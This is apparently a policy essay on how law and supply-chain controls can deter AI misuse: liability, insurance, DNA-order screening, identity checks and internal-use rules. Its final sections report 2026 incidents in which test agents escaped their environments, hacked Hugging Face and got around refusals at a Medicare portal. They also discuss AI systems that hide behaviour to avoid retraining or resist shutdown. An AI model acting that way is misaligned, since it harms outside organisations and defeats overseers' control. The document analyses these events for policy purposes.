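Some developers have money but cannot be found. An American plaintiff can sue an unnamed person and ask the judge to make a hosting site reveal who uploaded a file. This works if the uploader gave a real email address or used a home internet connection. If they signed up through Tor with a throwaway address, the site may have no information that identifies them.

Foreign developers may be hard to sue even when they are easy to identify. An American court generally needs evidence that they aimed their activities at the court's location, and publishing a free model file worldwide may not be enough. A victim who wins must then enforce the judgment where the developers keep their money. Courts in many countries refuse to enforce punitive damages, on which Weil's proposal depends.

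Even if the hospital's investigators find the model on the fraudster's computer, it may be a copy that one person fine-tuned, another merged with a different model and a third compressed to fit on a laptop. Each of them can blame the others. The California Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), where a woman whose mother had taken the drug DES during pregnancy could not tell which company had made the pills. The court let her sue companies that had made a substantial share of the drug, each of which would pay in proportion to its market share. That solution works only when the makers are solvent, their products are nearly identical and sales records exist. Free models vary widely, and nobody counts the copies. If the hospital does identify a solvent developer, that developer can still argue that the fraudster's crime broke the chain of causation.

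### The exemption for free software

The EU's new Product Liability Directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Supply is commercial if the developer charges a price, or requires users' personal data for any purpose other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. Uploading a program to an open repository is not in itself commercial. If a company builds a free model into a product it sells, the company is liable for defects in the model, and the volunteers who made it are not.

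It is unclear how far the directive's exemption for free software covers published weights. The recitals describe free software as software whose source code is openly shared and which anyone may use, modify and pass on. Many developers publish weights without the training code or data, and some licences forbid certain uses. A large company that gives away weights to attract customers for its other products might also be acting commercially, which would put it outside the exemption. Even where the exemption applies, victims can still sue under national negligence law.

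A separate exemption in the AI Act concerns regulatory duties, not compensation. It covers free and open-source AI systems unless they fall under the Act's bans, high-risk rules or transparency rules. Developers of open general-purpose models do not have to write most of the technical documentation unless the model poses systemic risk.

The argument for exempting volunteer developers from liability is that they earn nothing from their work and would stop publishing if one bug could ruin them. One objection is that the exemption covers people whom nobody monitors, but removing it would do little for victims if the volunteers could not pay anyway, and it would scare off the careful volunteers first.

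### The bankruptcy of Character.AI

Character.AI runs an app for chatting with invented characters. It stopped developing its own models after its founders left for Google in 2024, and relied on open ones from DeepSeek, Meta and others, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*. It is therefore an example of a modest firm that faces lawsuits while running models that richer firms paid to train.

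Several families sued Character.AI over the harm they said its chatbots had done to their children, including the death of the 14-year-old in the *Garcia* case. In January 2026, the company, its two founders and Google agreed to settle that case and four others on undisclosed terms (Duffy (2026), *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*), but the parties still had to draft and sign the formal documents (Los Angeles Times (2026), *Google and Character.AI to settle lawsuits alleging chatbots harmed teens*). On 12 October, Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, estimating its assets and liabilities at $50 million to $100 million each, according to Mint. The five settlements were not yet final or paid, according to F-NEWS's *Character.AI ist insolvent*, a German report that cites Reuters.

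Character.AI ran out of money mainly because its computing costs exceeded its revenue, not because of the lawsuits. It spent $56.1 million on computing between January and August 2026, or about $7 million a month, while its best month brought in $5.3 million, according to Business Today's *Character.AI bankruptcy explained* (2026). Legal costs added to the losses, and the company's banker said that litigation and regulatory trouble had deterred buyers. Of 28 potential buyers, only one made an offer, and the company could not use it (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers*).

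On 2 December, Character.AI announced that it would sell its app and business to a new company called Smirks and Pangs for $24.7 million in cash, and a technology licence to Disney for $20 million. Both sales still needed a judge's approval, and the hearing was set for 7 December (CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*). The two deals would raise at most $44.7 million in cash, less than the lowest estimate of what Character.AI owes. Injured people are normally ordinary unsecured creditors, so they are paid after any secured lenders and the lawyers and bankers who handle the bankruptcy.

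Character.ai asked the bankruptcy court to let it sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The app could then continue under a new owner while the people it harmed claim against whatever remains of the old company. The company says its 163 million users are not creditors, and planned to tell them about the case through blog posts and links in the app (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors*). Someone who was harmed but has not yet sued could easily miss the deadline to file a claim.

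Claimants have won a few points. The final draft of the sale rules no longer treated a creditor's silence as consent to the sale, according to Rijo (2026), *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules*. The judge also declined, for now, to approve releases that would protect Disney and former employees from lawsuits, according to Realtid's *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda*. About 40 states objected to the sale rules, and a group of them later asked the judge to reject the Disney deal. The five families may be in a better position than other claimants because Google, which can pay, was part of their settlements. But the terms are secret, so it is unclear how much of the money was to come from Google.

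Investors had valued Character.AI at $1 billion in 2023, before the harm occurred. By the time the families could expect payment, most of that value had gone. Disney hired 66 of its 86 employees, and Realtid reports that Disney expects to pay them $180 million over three years, nine times the price of the licence. A creditor can seize computers and code but has no claim on the future work of the staff. Shavell's argument about judgment-proof defendants therefore applies to many AI companies that look rich, because their ability to pay damages depends on what they still own when a court orders payment.

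### Compulsory insurance

A government could require anyone releasing a general model to have liability insurance. If an insurer covered the whole $1 billion loss and could see how careful the developer was, a fair premium would be $10 million for a careless developer and $1 million for a careful one. The $5 million precaution would then pay for itself, even for a developer with few assets. If the insurer could not tell the two apart, both would pay the same premium and the incentive would disappear. Shavell made this point in a 2005 paper on remedies for the problem.

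Insurers are cautious about AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI harm from general liability cover, but specialists such as Munich Re and Armilla sell policies for AI errors. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, though one of its sources said the true figure was much lower. Even $300 million would not be enough in the example, because taking the $5 million precaution would save the developer only about $2.7 million in fair premiums. The developer would need other assets at risk before the precaution made sense.

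Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubt that insurers would make AI developers much safer. Their evidence comes from cyber insurance, where insurers lacked good data on which safeguards work and competed for customers partly by asking few questions. Fear of lawsuits also led companies to run investigations through lawyers, which kept the findings from people who could have learned from them. These problems would probably be worse for AI, because insurers have even less data on past losses. Insurers did eventually demand some basic protections after ransomware became expensive, so they can learn, but only from accidents that happen often.

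Compulsory insurance would reach companies that need bank accounts, customers and contracts, but the five developers could ignore it. About one American driver in seven is uninsured, according to the Insurance Research Council, even though every car must carry a number plate that police can check. Insurance would be harder to enforce on developers who post files to a hosting site, because the files carry no equivalent of a number plate.

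### Bonds and minimum assets

Instead of insurance, the law could require a developer to deposit money for the state to pay victims, or to prove that it owns enough to pay them itself. Either requirement gives the developer something to lose, and nobody has to judge how careful it is. But in the example the sum would have to exceed $556 million, which would exclude nearly every start-up and university. Shavell pointed out that a minimum-assets rule can exclude people whose work would do more good than harm.

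A smaller bond would keep the field open but remove most of the incentive. Legislators also tend to leave such amounts unchanged. The minimum bond for cleaning up wells on a US federal oil lease stayed at $10,000 from 1960 until the government raised it to $150,000 in 2024. Like insurance, bonds affect only developers who ask for permission. The five could publish their weights without posting one, and a regulator would have to find them before punishing them.

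### Investors and parent companies

Shareholders can normally lose no more than they invested. Courts can hold them liable for a company's debts if they abused the company form, for instance by mixing its money with their own, but rarely do. Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991) that shareholders should pay for injuries the company cannot cover, in proportion to their holdings. A venture capital fund would then have a reason to ask about safety before investing, though the added risk might also lead it to invest in something else.

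The families who sued Character.AI were able to pursue a richer defendant, Google, without any such reform. According to Futurism's *Did Google Test an Experimental AI on Kids, With Tragic Results?*, Garcia's lawsuit alleged that Character.AI was a vehicle for dangerous technology that Google would eventually control. Google had licensed the technology for $2.7 billion and hired the founders, but it replied that Character.AI was a separate company whose models it had not designed or managed. The Russian report *Disney наняла сотрудников Character.AI и хочет получить её технологии* (2026) states that the judge let the claims against Google continue. Google settled before trial, so no court decided whether it was responsible.

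Holding investors liable would work for funded start-ups and subsidiaries, which matter a great deal while training costs millions. It would not work for the five developers, who could buy their computers with their savings and so would have no investor to sue.

### Hosts and deployers

When a developer has no money, lawmakers can make the next solvent company in the chain pay. The EU directive does this for companies that build a free model into a commercial product. It also lets an injured person claim against a distributor, such as the shop that sold the AI product, if no responsible company exists in the EU and the distributor fails to name its own supplier within a month of being asked.

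When a developer cannot pay or cannot be found, deployers are the best target for liability. They choose the model, see how it behaves in their own product and earn money from it. They can also refuse models that come without test results, which would put some pressure on developers whom the law cannot reach. Character.AI was a deployer, and its bankruptcy shows that shifting liability to deployers helps only if they can pay.

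Making hosts liable for the models they store would probably remove many useful models along with the dangerous ones. A site that stores a million free files earns very little from each, so if it had to pay for the harm they caused, it would probably delete most of them or demand proof of insurance from uploaders. In the United States, Section 230 protects hosts from most such claims anyway. Developers who cannot pay or cannot be found would find host liability harder to ignore than an insurance rule, because respectable sites would turn them away. But they could still share files directly between users' computers, and if a fraudster ran a copy at home, no solvent company would be involved.

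### Funds for victims

A compensation fund can pay victims even if nobody finds the person responsible. Britain's Motor Insurers' Bureau pays people injured by uninsured and untraced drivers. All motor insurers fund it and pass the cost on to their customers. The EU's Product Liability Directive allows member states to set up similar schemes for victims of defective products when nobody can be held liable or the liable company is insolvent, preferably without using public money.

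An AI fund would need a levy on something, such as AI companies or graphics cards. A levy on AI companies would make careful, registered developers pay for harm done by anonymous ones. A levy on graphics cards would spread the cost more widely, and even the five developers would contribute when they bought their computers. Many European countries already do something similar for music, charging a few euros on phones or storage devices because nobody can bill each person who copies a song.

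But they would pay the same amount whether or not they tested their model, so a fund gives developers no incentive to be careful. It can try to recover the money from anyone it identifies, but those defendants may be unable to pay. A fund that collected $100 million a year could reimburse many hospitals for losses from fraudulent emails, but it would need ten years of income to cover a single $1 billion accident.

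## Controls on what a harmful use needs

To start an epidemic or steal from a hospital, an attacker with a capable model still needs genetic material, a bank account to receive the money, or a computer with an unpatched flaw. Whoever controls these things can deny them to the attacker, even if nobody knows who trained the model and everybody has a copy. In the formula for expected harm, this mainly lowers *s*, the chance that an attempt succeeds.

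### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Laboratories buy synthetic DNA by sending its sequence to a company that makes the molecule and ships it, so the company can see who is buying and what they want to make. Staff of Sentinel Bio, a charity that funds screening work, argue in IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) that almost every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen depends on such a purchase. They and their partners assessed more than 200 other points where governments could intervene, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and found none as promising.

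Gammack, in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, describes how companies like the one he runs screen DNA orders. The supplier compares each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, it looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. A vaccine researcher can usually explain such an order, but an unknown customer with no laboratory probably can't.

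Suppliers can compare sequences cheaply, but checking customers costs more. IFP cites a study in which a human reviewer cost $14.04 per customer and an AI-assisted check cost $1.18. A gene typically sells for $70 to $210, so a supplier that skips the human check can undercut its competitors.

Few governments require screening:

| Place | Position in late 2026 | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|
| United States | White House policy of 5 November 2026, fully in force from October 2027 | Anyone who receives federal life-science funding, and suppliers who want to sell to them |
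| European Union | The proposed Biotech Act would require screening | Nobody yet |
| United Kingdom | Guidance from 2024, with legislation under consideration | Nobody yet |

Under the American policy, federally funded researchers may buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, these suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more DNA letters, verify customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy will also require benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory, to refuse any job that approved screening software has not authorised, as New York wants 3D printers to do. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

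Private laboratories and individuals can still buy from anyone, and a later president can change the policy. A bipartisan Senate bill would direct the Commerce Department to require screening of all orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter in June calling for such a law, as did American DNA manufacturers (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)). In Britain, ministers are considering whether to amend existing laws, according to The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*.

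IFP reports that a 2025 study of the voluntary system found many suppliers shipping potentially dangerous sequences without adequate screening. Other experts disputed its methods, but several unpublished studies also concluded that screening across the industry was inadequate. Some suppliers that claimed to screen did it poorly. An earlier American framework let suppliers vouch for themselves, but under the new policy the standards agency NIST will test them, though it may not have the money to do this properly.

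### How many suppliers have to screen

About 200 companies make gene-length DNA. Yassif, a biosecurity specialist at NTI, has estimated that about one in five orders goes unscreened. An attacker needs only one company that doesn't screen, however small its market share. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* warns that a single lax supplier can defeat the system for everyone.

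IFP argues that screening can still work when some suppliers are lax, as long as attackers can't tell which ones. It compares screening to LoJack, a hidden transmitter that let American police track stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced LoJack, even though fewer than 2% of cars had it, because thieves couldn't tell which cars did.

A simplified version of IFP's model shows what this depends on. Let *c* be the share of suppliers that screen, *e* the chance that a screening supplier catches a dangerous order, and *r* the chance that a refusal ends the plan, because the police intervene or the buyer gives up. If the buyer picks suppliers at random and otherwise keeps trying, the chance of eventually getting the material is

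(1 − ce) / (1 − ce(1 − r))

The table assumes that *e* is 90%, IFP's target, and that *r* is 50%, which is only a guess. The first three rows assume that every supplier in the places named screens and no other supplier does.

| Who screens | Share of suppliers | Chance that the buyer succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 25% | 87% |
| United States and EU | 36% | 81% |
| United States, EU and China | 69% | 55% |
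| IFP's target | 80% | 44% |
| Every supplier | 100% | 18% |

Western laws would therefore achieve little unless Chinese suppliers also screened, as some already do voluntarily. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that access to the American market may persuade others. IFP knows of a German supplier that bought a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants.

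If refusals have no consequences, *r* is zero and the buyer always succeeds eventually, so reporting suspicious orders matters as much as refusing them. The buyer also succeeds if he knows of one supplier that doesn't screen. This is a problem for the American policy, because researchers need to know which suppliers are certified, but a public list would help an attacker avoid them. A law covering every supplier would not have this problem.

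### Ways around DNA screening

Sentinel Bio's staff have become more cautious since publishing their plan. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, write that screening only gene-length orders is no longer enough because new techniques can join short fragments, and that AI agents may make many current screening methods inadequate. Short fragments are harder to recognise, and up to five times as many companies make them. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports that Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, has the same worry about the American policy's 50-letter minimum. In the same article, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that benchtop machines already in use are exempt, and that scientists can alter organisms without ordering new DNA.

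AI can also disguise a sequence. A study in Science found that AI design tools from around 2023 could rewrite dangerous proteins so that screening software missed them. Developers have since updated the software. In laboratory tests, rewritten versions of harmless proteins did not reliably keep their function. This is reassuring about 2023 tools, but probably less so about later ones. Monrad and colleagues say they would give screening a lower priority if it became less robust. Sentinel Bio has started a programme on other things an attacker might need, such as live pathogens and the services of commercial laboratories.

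### Repairing computers before a capability spreads

Someone breaking into a network needs a weak target. Suppose a fraudster uses a downloaded model to attack a hospital's computers. The model identifies the software they run and tries known flaws. If the hospital has installed the latest updates, those attempts fail. If staff need a second device to log in, a stolen password is not enough. Good backups reduce the damage if the attacker gets in anyway.

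The hospital needs time to do all this. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why it may get some. More efficient training lets more people afford a given capability, but it also lets developers with large clusters build more capable models. These developers will therefore usually discover a dangerous capability before it becomes cheap, and can warn governments or help build defences.

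Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, calls this interval an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She thinks governments should use the buffer to prepare, because trying to stop a capability from ever spreading would require increasingly intrusive controls. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sorts the preparations into measures that avoid a harmful use, defend against it, or remedy its effects. For the hospital, these might be a bank refusing the fraudster an account, a patched server, and backups, respectively.

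The buffer may be short, because a rival could publish comparable weights within months. If Byrnes is right and a small team finds a cheap route to general AI first, there may be no buffer, because no large developer would have had the capability earlier.

Early access lets defenders start work before everyone else has the model. Britain announced an AI Biosecurity Lab in October 2026 to speed up outbreak detection and vaccine development. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the lab trusted access to their models, along with computing and technical support, in commitments worth up to £200 million (Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026)). Software companies could use early access to search their own code for flaws. In the 2025 final of a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, automated systems found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43, at an average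 cost of about $150 a task.

But a fix only helps once somebody installs it. Microsoft published a fix in March 2017 for the flaw that the WannaCry ransomware exploited two months later. The attack still disrupted about a third of England's NHS hospital trusts, and the National Audit Office concluded that basic security measures could have prevented it. Some hospital equipment runs software that is hard to update. Attackers can also study a published fix to find the flaw, and AI can help them exploit it before everyone has installed the fix.

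An attacker needs only one weak computer, so defenders have to protect all of them. If 950 of 1,000 hospitals install a security update, a criminal gang with time to attack only ten at random will probably find at most one without it. A gang with cheap AI agents can try all 1,000 and find all 50. Partial patching therefore loses much of its value as attacks become cheaper.

### Identity checks for people and AI agents

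A thief who steals money electronically needs somewhere to send it. In February 2016, hackers inside the network of Bangladesh's central bank sent 35 requests to move $951 million out of its account in New York. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York blocked 30 of them. A bank along the route questioned a $20 million transfer to Sri Lanka because the thieves had misspelled "foundation". The other four transfers sent $81 million to accounts in Manila opened with false identity documents, and most of that money vanished through casinos.

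A language model would have spelled the word correctly, so banks can no longer count on such mistakes. A proper identity check in Manila would still have helped. Banks in most countries must identify customers before opening an account, and many also compare the name on a payment with the name on the receiving account. If the fraudster's email persuades the hospital to pay a false invoice, the name comparison can stop the payment however well the email is written.

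AI also makes the identity checks easier to fool. The US Treasury's financial crime unit warned in November 2024 that criminals were using AI-generated documents and images to open accounts. Banks can respond by reading the chip in a passport or asking customers to visit a branch, but criminals could still pay people for the use of their real accounts.

When an AI agent pays a bill or places an order, the bank also needs to know whom the agent acts for and what it may do. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each running copy of an AI system an identifier linked to information about it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South and colleagues, 2025) adapts the technology that websites use for logins. In this design, the agent carries three digital credentials, which identify the user, identify the agent, and record what the user has allowed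 it to do.

Suppose the hospital lets an agent pay its regular suppliers up to £10,000 each. A fraudulent email tricks the agent into sending £8,000 to a new account. The bank reads the third credential, sees that the recipient is not on the list, and refuses the payment without having to detect the fraud or know which model wrote the email.

The fraudster's own agent would have no valid credential, but it could use an ordinary web browser and pretend to be a person. To prevent this, websites would have to ask people for credentials too. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) suggest "personhood credentials", which would let people prove they are human without revealing who they are. An issuer would give each person only one, so a fraudster could not easily run thousands of accounts. The main danger is that issuers could shut people out of much of the internet. Identity checks for agents are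 therefore much easier to justify at a bank, which already identifies its customers, than on a discussion forum.

### Substitutes and poorer countries

People who can't get a controlled input look for another source or another method. In 1995, the US government shut down two companies that supplied over half of the ingredients for illegal methamphetamine. Carlos Dobkin and Nancy Nicosia found that the drug's price tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%, while related hospital admissions halved. The price returned to normal within four months, and most of the other effects faded within eighteen months.

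That search for substitutes required people with contacts and some knowledge of chemistry. General AI could do part of the search for anyone, including people who would otherwise have given up. Synthetic DNA seems harder to replace than most inputs, since suppliers need advanced equipment to make long, accurate sequences. But nobody has tested whether that holds when people have help from a model as capable as a skilled biologist.

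Poorer countries can't easily pay for many of these defences. Police said Bangladesh's central bank had no firewall and relied on second-hand network switches that cost about $10. The Covid-19 vaccine rollout was the fastest in history, but low-income countries still waited more than two years for adequate coverage. Identity checks also exclude the roughly 800 million people who have no official proof of identity. DNA screening is a partial exception, because suppliers are concentrated in a few richer places and people everywhere are protected when those suppliers refuse an order.

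### Harms with no bottleneck

| Harm | What it needs besides a model | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered epidemic | Genetic material and laboratory work | A few hundred suppliers, plus commercial laboratories |
| Payment fraud | An account to receive the money | Thousands of banks and payment firms |
| Network break-in | A computer with an unrepaired flaw | The owner of each computer |
| Fake intimate images | A photo of the victim | Nobody, until someone publishes the image |
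| Persuasion and propaganda | Somebody who will listen | Platforms, if the message passes through one |

Only the first harm in the table needs a physical input that few suppliers sell. Fraud has a financial need that is nearly as useful for control, although there are many more banks than DNA suppliers. Break-ins need an input that defenders can reduce but no single firm can withhold.

Persuasion requires no physical materials. Platforms can limit how many accounts one person runs, which would make it harder to fake a crowd. But they can do nothing about a downloaded chatbot that slowly talks its user into believing something false or harming himself, because the conversation takes place on the user's own computer and needs no further supplies, payments or permission from anyone.

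## AI systems that are never released or that act on their own

Most of the measures discussed so far work only when somebody sells, publishes or openly uses an AI system. A developer could keep a model private and use it to trade shares, do research or build a stronger model. A system could also do damage that nobody asked for, and software cannot be fined or imprisoned. Both problems arose in the summer of 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into other organisations' computers.

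### Rules on internal use

Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, calls it an open question how far the EU's AI Act covers a system that never leaves the company that built it, but leans towards coverage. The Act applies to providers who put an AI system "into service", which it defines to include supplying a system for one's own use in the EU. For general-purpose models, the duties begin when the developer places the model on the market. But one of the Act's recitals treats a model as on the market once its developer has built it into a system and put that system into service.

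The same recital lifts these duties if the developer uses the model only for internal processes that don't affect people's rights and aren't essential to a product or service for others. A private trading model would probably qualify. The Act also exempts systems that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research. Pistillo interprets the limits of this exemption using a distinction from EU chemicals law between small experiments under controlled conditions and research aimed at a product. On that reading, the Act would exempt a model trained to study how neural networks work but would cover one that helps a company improve its next commercial model. He accepts that the distinction is blurry, because a general discovery may later end up in a product.

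California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act explicitly mention internal use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) reviews both laws as they stood in January 2026. Each requires large developers to give officials quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. California allows 15 days to report an incident and protects whistleblowers, while New York allows 72 hours and requires developers to register. Neither law lets officials check the summaries independently, and neither defines "extensively", a key word in determining which internal use is covered. A federal bill introduced in September 2025 would not go as far, because officials could enforce it only after a system had left the company.

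China's Interim Measures don't apply to private use, but since October 2024 Chinese investors have had to file a report before they start trading shares by computer program.

| Private use | EU | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading for one's own profit | AI Act probably requires little; investment firms must tell supervisors that they trade by algorithm | Investors must report programmed trading | Very large traders must register |
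| Building a stronger model to sell | Probably covered by the AI Act | Exempt from the Interim Measures | State laws require reports from the largest developers |
| Fraud or hacking | Criminal law | Criminal law | Criminal law |

The five developers in the rented office could avoid most of these rules. Their model is far below California's compute threshold, and if they asked it which shares to buy and typed in the orders themselves, they would probably not count as programmed traders.

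### What could start an investigation

After a public release, regulators can learn about an AI system from sources such as users' complaints, researchers' tests and press reports. Kwon and Casper point out that internal use produces none of these, so officials learn only what the company tells them. The federal bill would let officials demand code and model weights, but they would first have to know which company to ask. American nuclear inspectors, by contrast, work inside the power plants.

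Private use can still leave traces. A bank may ask where a customer's sudden income comes from, and stock exchanges look for patterns that suggest manipulation. But profiting steadily from good forecasts is legal, so neither check would give the police a reason to search the office. A colleague who falls out with the others might talk, though a group of five has few potential whistleblowers. Barnett suggests tracing AI chips through sales records and financial intelligence. That works for data-centre hardware, but a purchase of twenty gaming computers would hardly stand out.

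Victims of a break-in are the most likely to report it, because it leaves records on their computers. Using a private model to build a stronger one has no victims, at least until the stronger model does harm. Barnett is especially worried about this use and notes that its dangers may be less apparent than those of a model that can do immediate damage. He suggests placing permanent inspectors at AI companies, but they would help only at companies the government already knows about.

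### The agent incidents of 2026

The best-known incident began during internal tests of OpenAI models' cybersecurity skills. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the models, running with reduced safeguards, escaped a test environment and got into Hugging Face's systems. The main one was a research model that OpenAI had never released. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days after the last of the roughly 17,600 actions its investigators recovered.

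OpenAI had been investigating too, but it did not know that its own agents had carried out the attack. It found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI published its first account on 21 July.

The attack led OpenAI to review its earlier tests, and it found a break-in that no one had noticed. On 19 June, Australian time, an agent researching medical spending had got into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent was refused at first and then found a way around the refusals. It viewed aggregate statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no sign that it had seen patients' records. The deputy prime minister called the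 impact "relatively minor".

According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI had recorded the break-in by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, and took another 29 days to tell the agency that runs Medicare. It sent the message to an email address meant for tips from the public, and staff opened it about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the break-in nine days after OpenAI sent the message. Australia's inquiry will also examine why the government's own systems missed the intrusion (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026)).

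Anthropic itself revealed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The tests dated back to April, so the earliest break-in may have stayed secret for more than three months.

There are probably more cases than the known ones. California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents, but had told investigators about more than 80. IBTimes UK notes that the incidents were not all successful attacks and that no court has tested the claims. The outside review of the Hugging Face attack was also limited, as OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report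 on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

### Deterring the makers

An AI agent pays no fine and keeps no profit, so Becker's model of deterrence does not apply to it. OpenAI said its models had acted only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem", and Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". A developer can retrain a system or switch it off, and a system that planned far enough ahead might behave well to avoid this. But it would also have a reason to hide what it was doing.

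The law can still punish the people who built the system if it can connect them to the damage. Criminal law often doesn't allow this, because hacking offences usually require intent and nobody at OpenAI seems to have wanted the break-ins. Australia has set up a taskforce to consider whether there was a crime, whether to involve the police, and whether existing law suits AI agents (ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*). The government also plans an AI safety law for 2027.

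Civil law is easier to apply because carelessness can be enough for liability. Bonk reports that California argues the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI's technical report may help the state because, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), it shows that the company failed to act on several warning signs in the weeks before the attack. CyberScoop dates the behaviour behind the attack to May.

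By early December, the main legal consequences were three lawsuits against OpenAI. California filed one, and the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology filed another, which relies partly on California's computer-access law, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* (2026). In the third, Florida's attorney general asks a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards that an outside party has approved.

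The fines could be small. California seeks $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. The total would be $400,000 if a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, or $88 million if it counted each of the 17,600 recorded actions at Hugging Face. An injunction would probably matter more to OpenAI than either sum.

These companies have a great deal to lose and are easy to find. After the July attack, OpenAI restricted its agents' internet access and increased monitoring, and it says it slowed development and held back a model that did not meet its safety standards. The pressure evidently had some effect, but the new controls were imperfect. California alleges that another agent escaped its test environment on 20 September. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the training run continued for two hours.

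The five developers would have no security team to review old test records and little reason to report what they found. If their agent attacked a hospital through the office's internet connection, investigators might trace the attack to them. The hospital could then sue, but it would have the usual trouble collecting damages from people who own almost nothing.

A fine or a court order also achieves little if the makers can no longer stop the system. Barnett describes future AI systems that could obtain computing power, copy themselves to new servers and adapt to attempts to shut them down. Not all such systems would be dangerous. For stopping a dangerous one, he cites a RAND report that considers shutting down the global internet or using electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics on the ground, but he thinks even these might not work.

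### Barnett's argument for preventing training

Barnett concludes that governments have to stop dangerous models from being trained in the first place. His argument has four premises:

1. Some models would be catastrophically dangerous, meaning that they could cause catastrophic harm directly, help substantially to build a model that could, or become such a model after modification.
2. Once a developer has trained one, nobody can verify that every copy is gone.
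3. Running a copy takes only a few GPUs, far fewer than training it.
4. Governments can't reliably watch every small cluster that could run one.

The second premise rests on how developers train models, spreading copies of the weights across many chips and saving many more along the way. Even if tamper-proof logs recorded all these copies, someone could extract the weights by measuring physical signals from the hardware. The developer has the best opportunity to do so, and might want to keep a copy because the weights are so valuable.

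The premise seems sound, but it matters most for disasters that a single successful attempt could cause, because one hidden copy may be enough. Barnett is also thinking of rival states, which would want proof that the other side had kept no copies. Police who raid the rented office and wipe the computers could be fairly confident, even without such proof, that no copy remained, provided the five had not sent the file to anyone.

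The third premise could fail for some models. Developers can make a model more capable by letting it work on a problem for longer, which uses more computing power. Barnett accepts that if dangerous results required a lot of this extra computation, perhaps only large clusters could produce them, and governments could monitor those clusters.

Cheap training removes Barnett's main remedy, though it does not refute any of the premises. Governments could no longer prevent training by controlling chips, so they would have to stop people from discovering or spreading the cheap method. Barnett would restrict research that makes training more efficient, but he admits that such restrictions would be much less effective once AI systems could do the research themselves.

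### Replies to Barnett

One reply is that AI systems improve gradually, so weaker systems will cause smaller accidents before any system can cause a catastrophe, giving governments time to tighten the rules. This assumes that small accidents do come first and that people act on them. The events of 2026 support the first assumption. The agents' behaviour appeared in May, a minor break-in followed in June, and the attack that everyone noticed came in July. Evidence for the second is mixed, because OpenAI missed the early signs and responded seriously only after the July attack.

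The pattern might also not hold for a new kind of algorithm. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes guesses that once his brain-like approach produces anything impressive, it might take no more than 30 person-years of further research to far exceed human ability. Five people could do that much work in six years, and they might not tell anyone about their small accidents. Barnett adds that nobody knows how to recognise a point of no return in advance, so governments may identify the last useful warning only after that point has passed.

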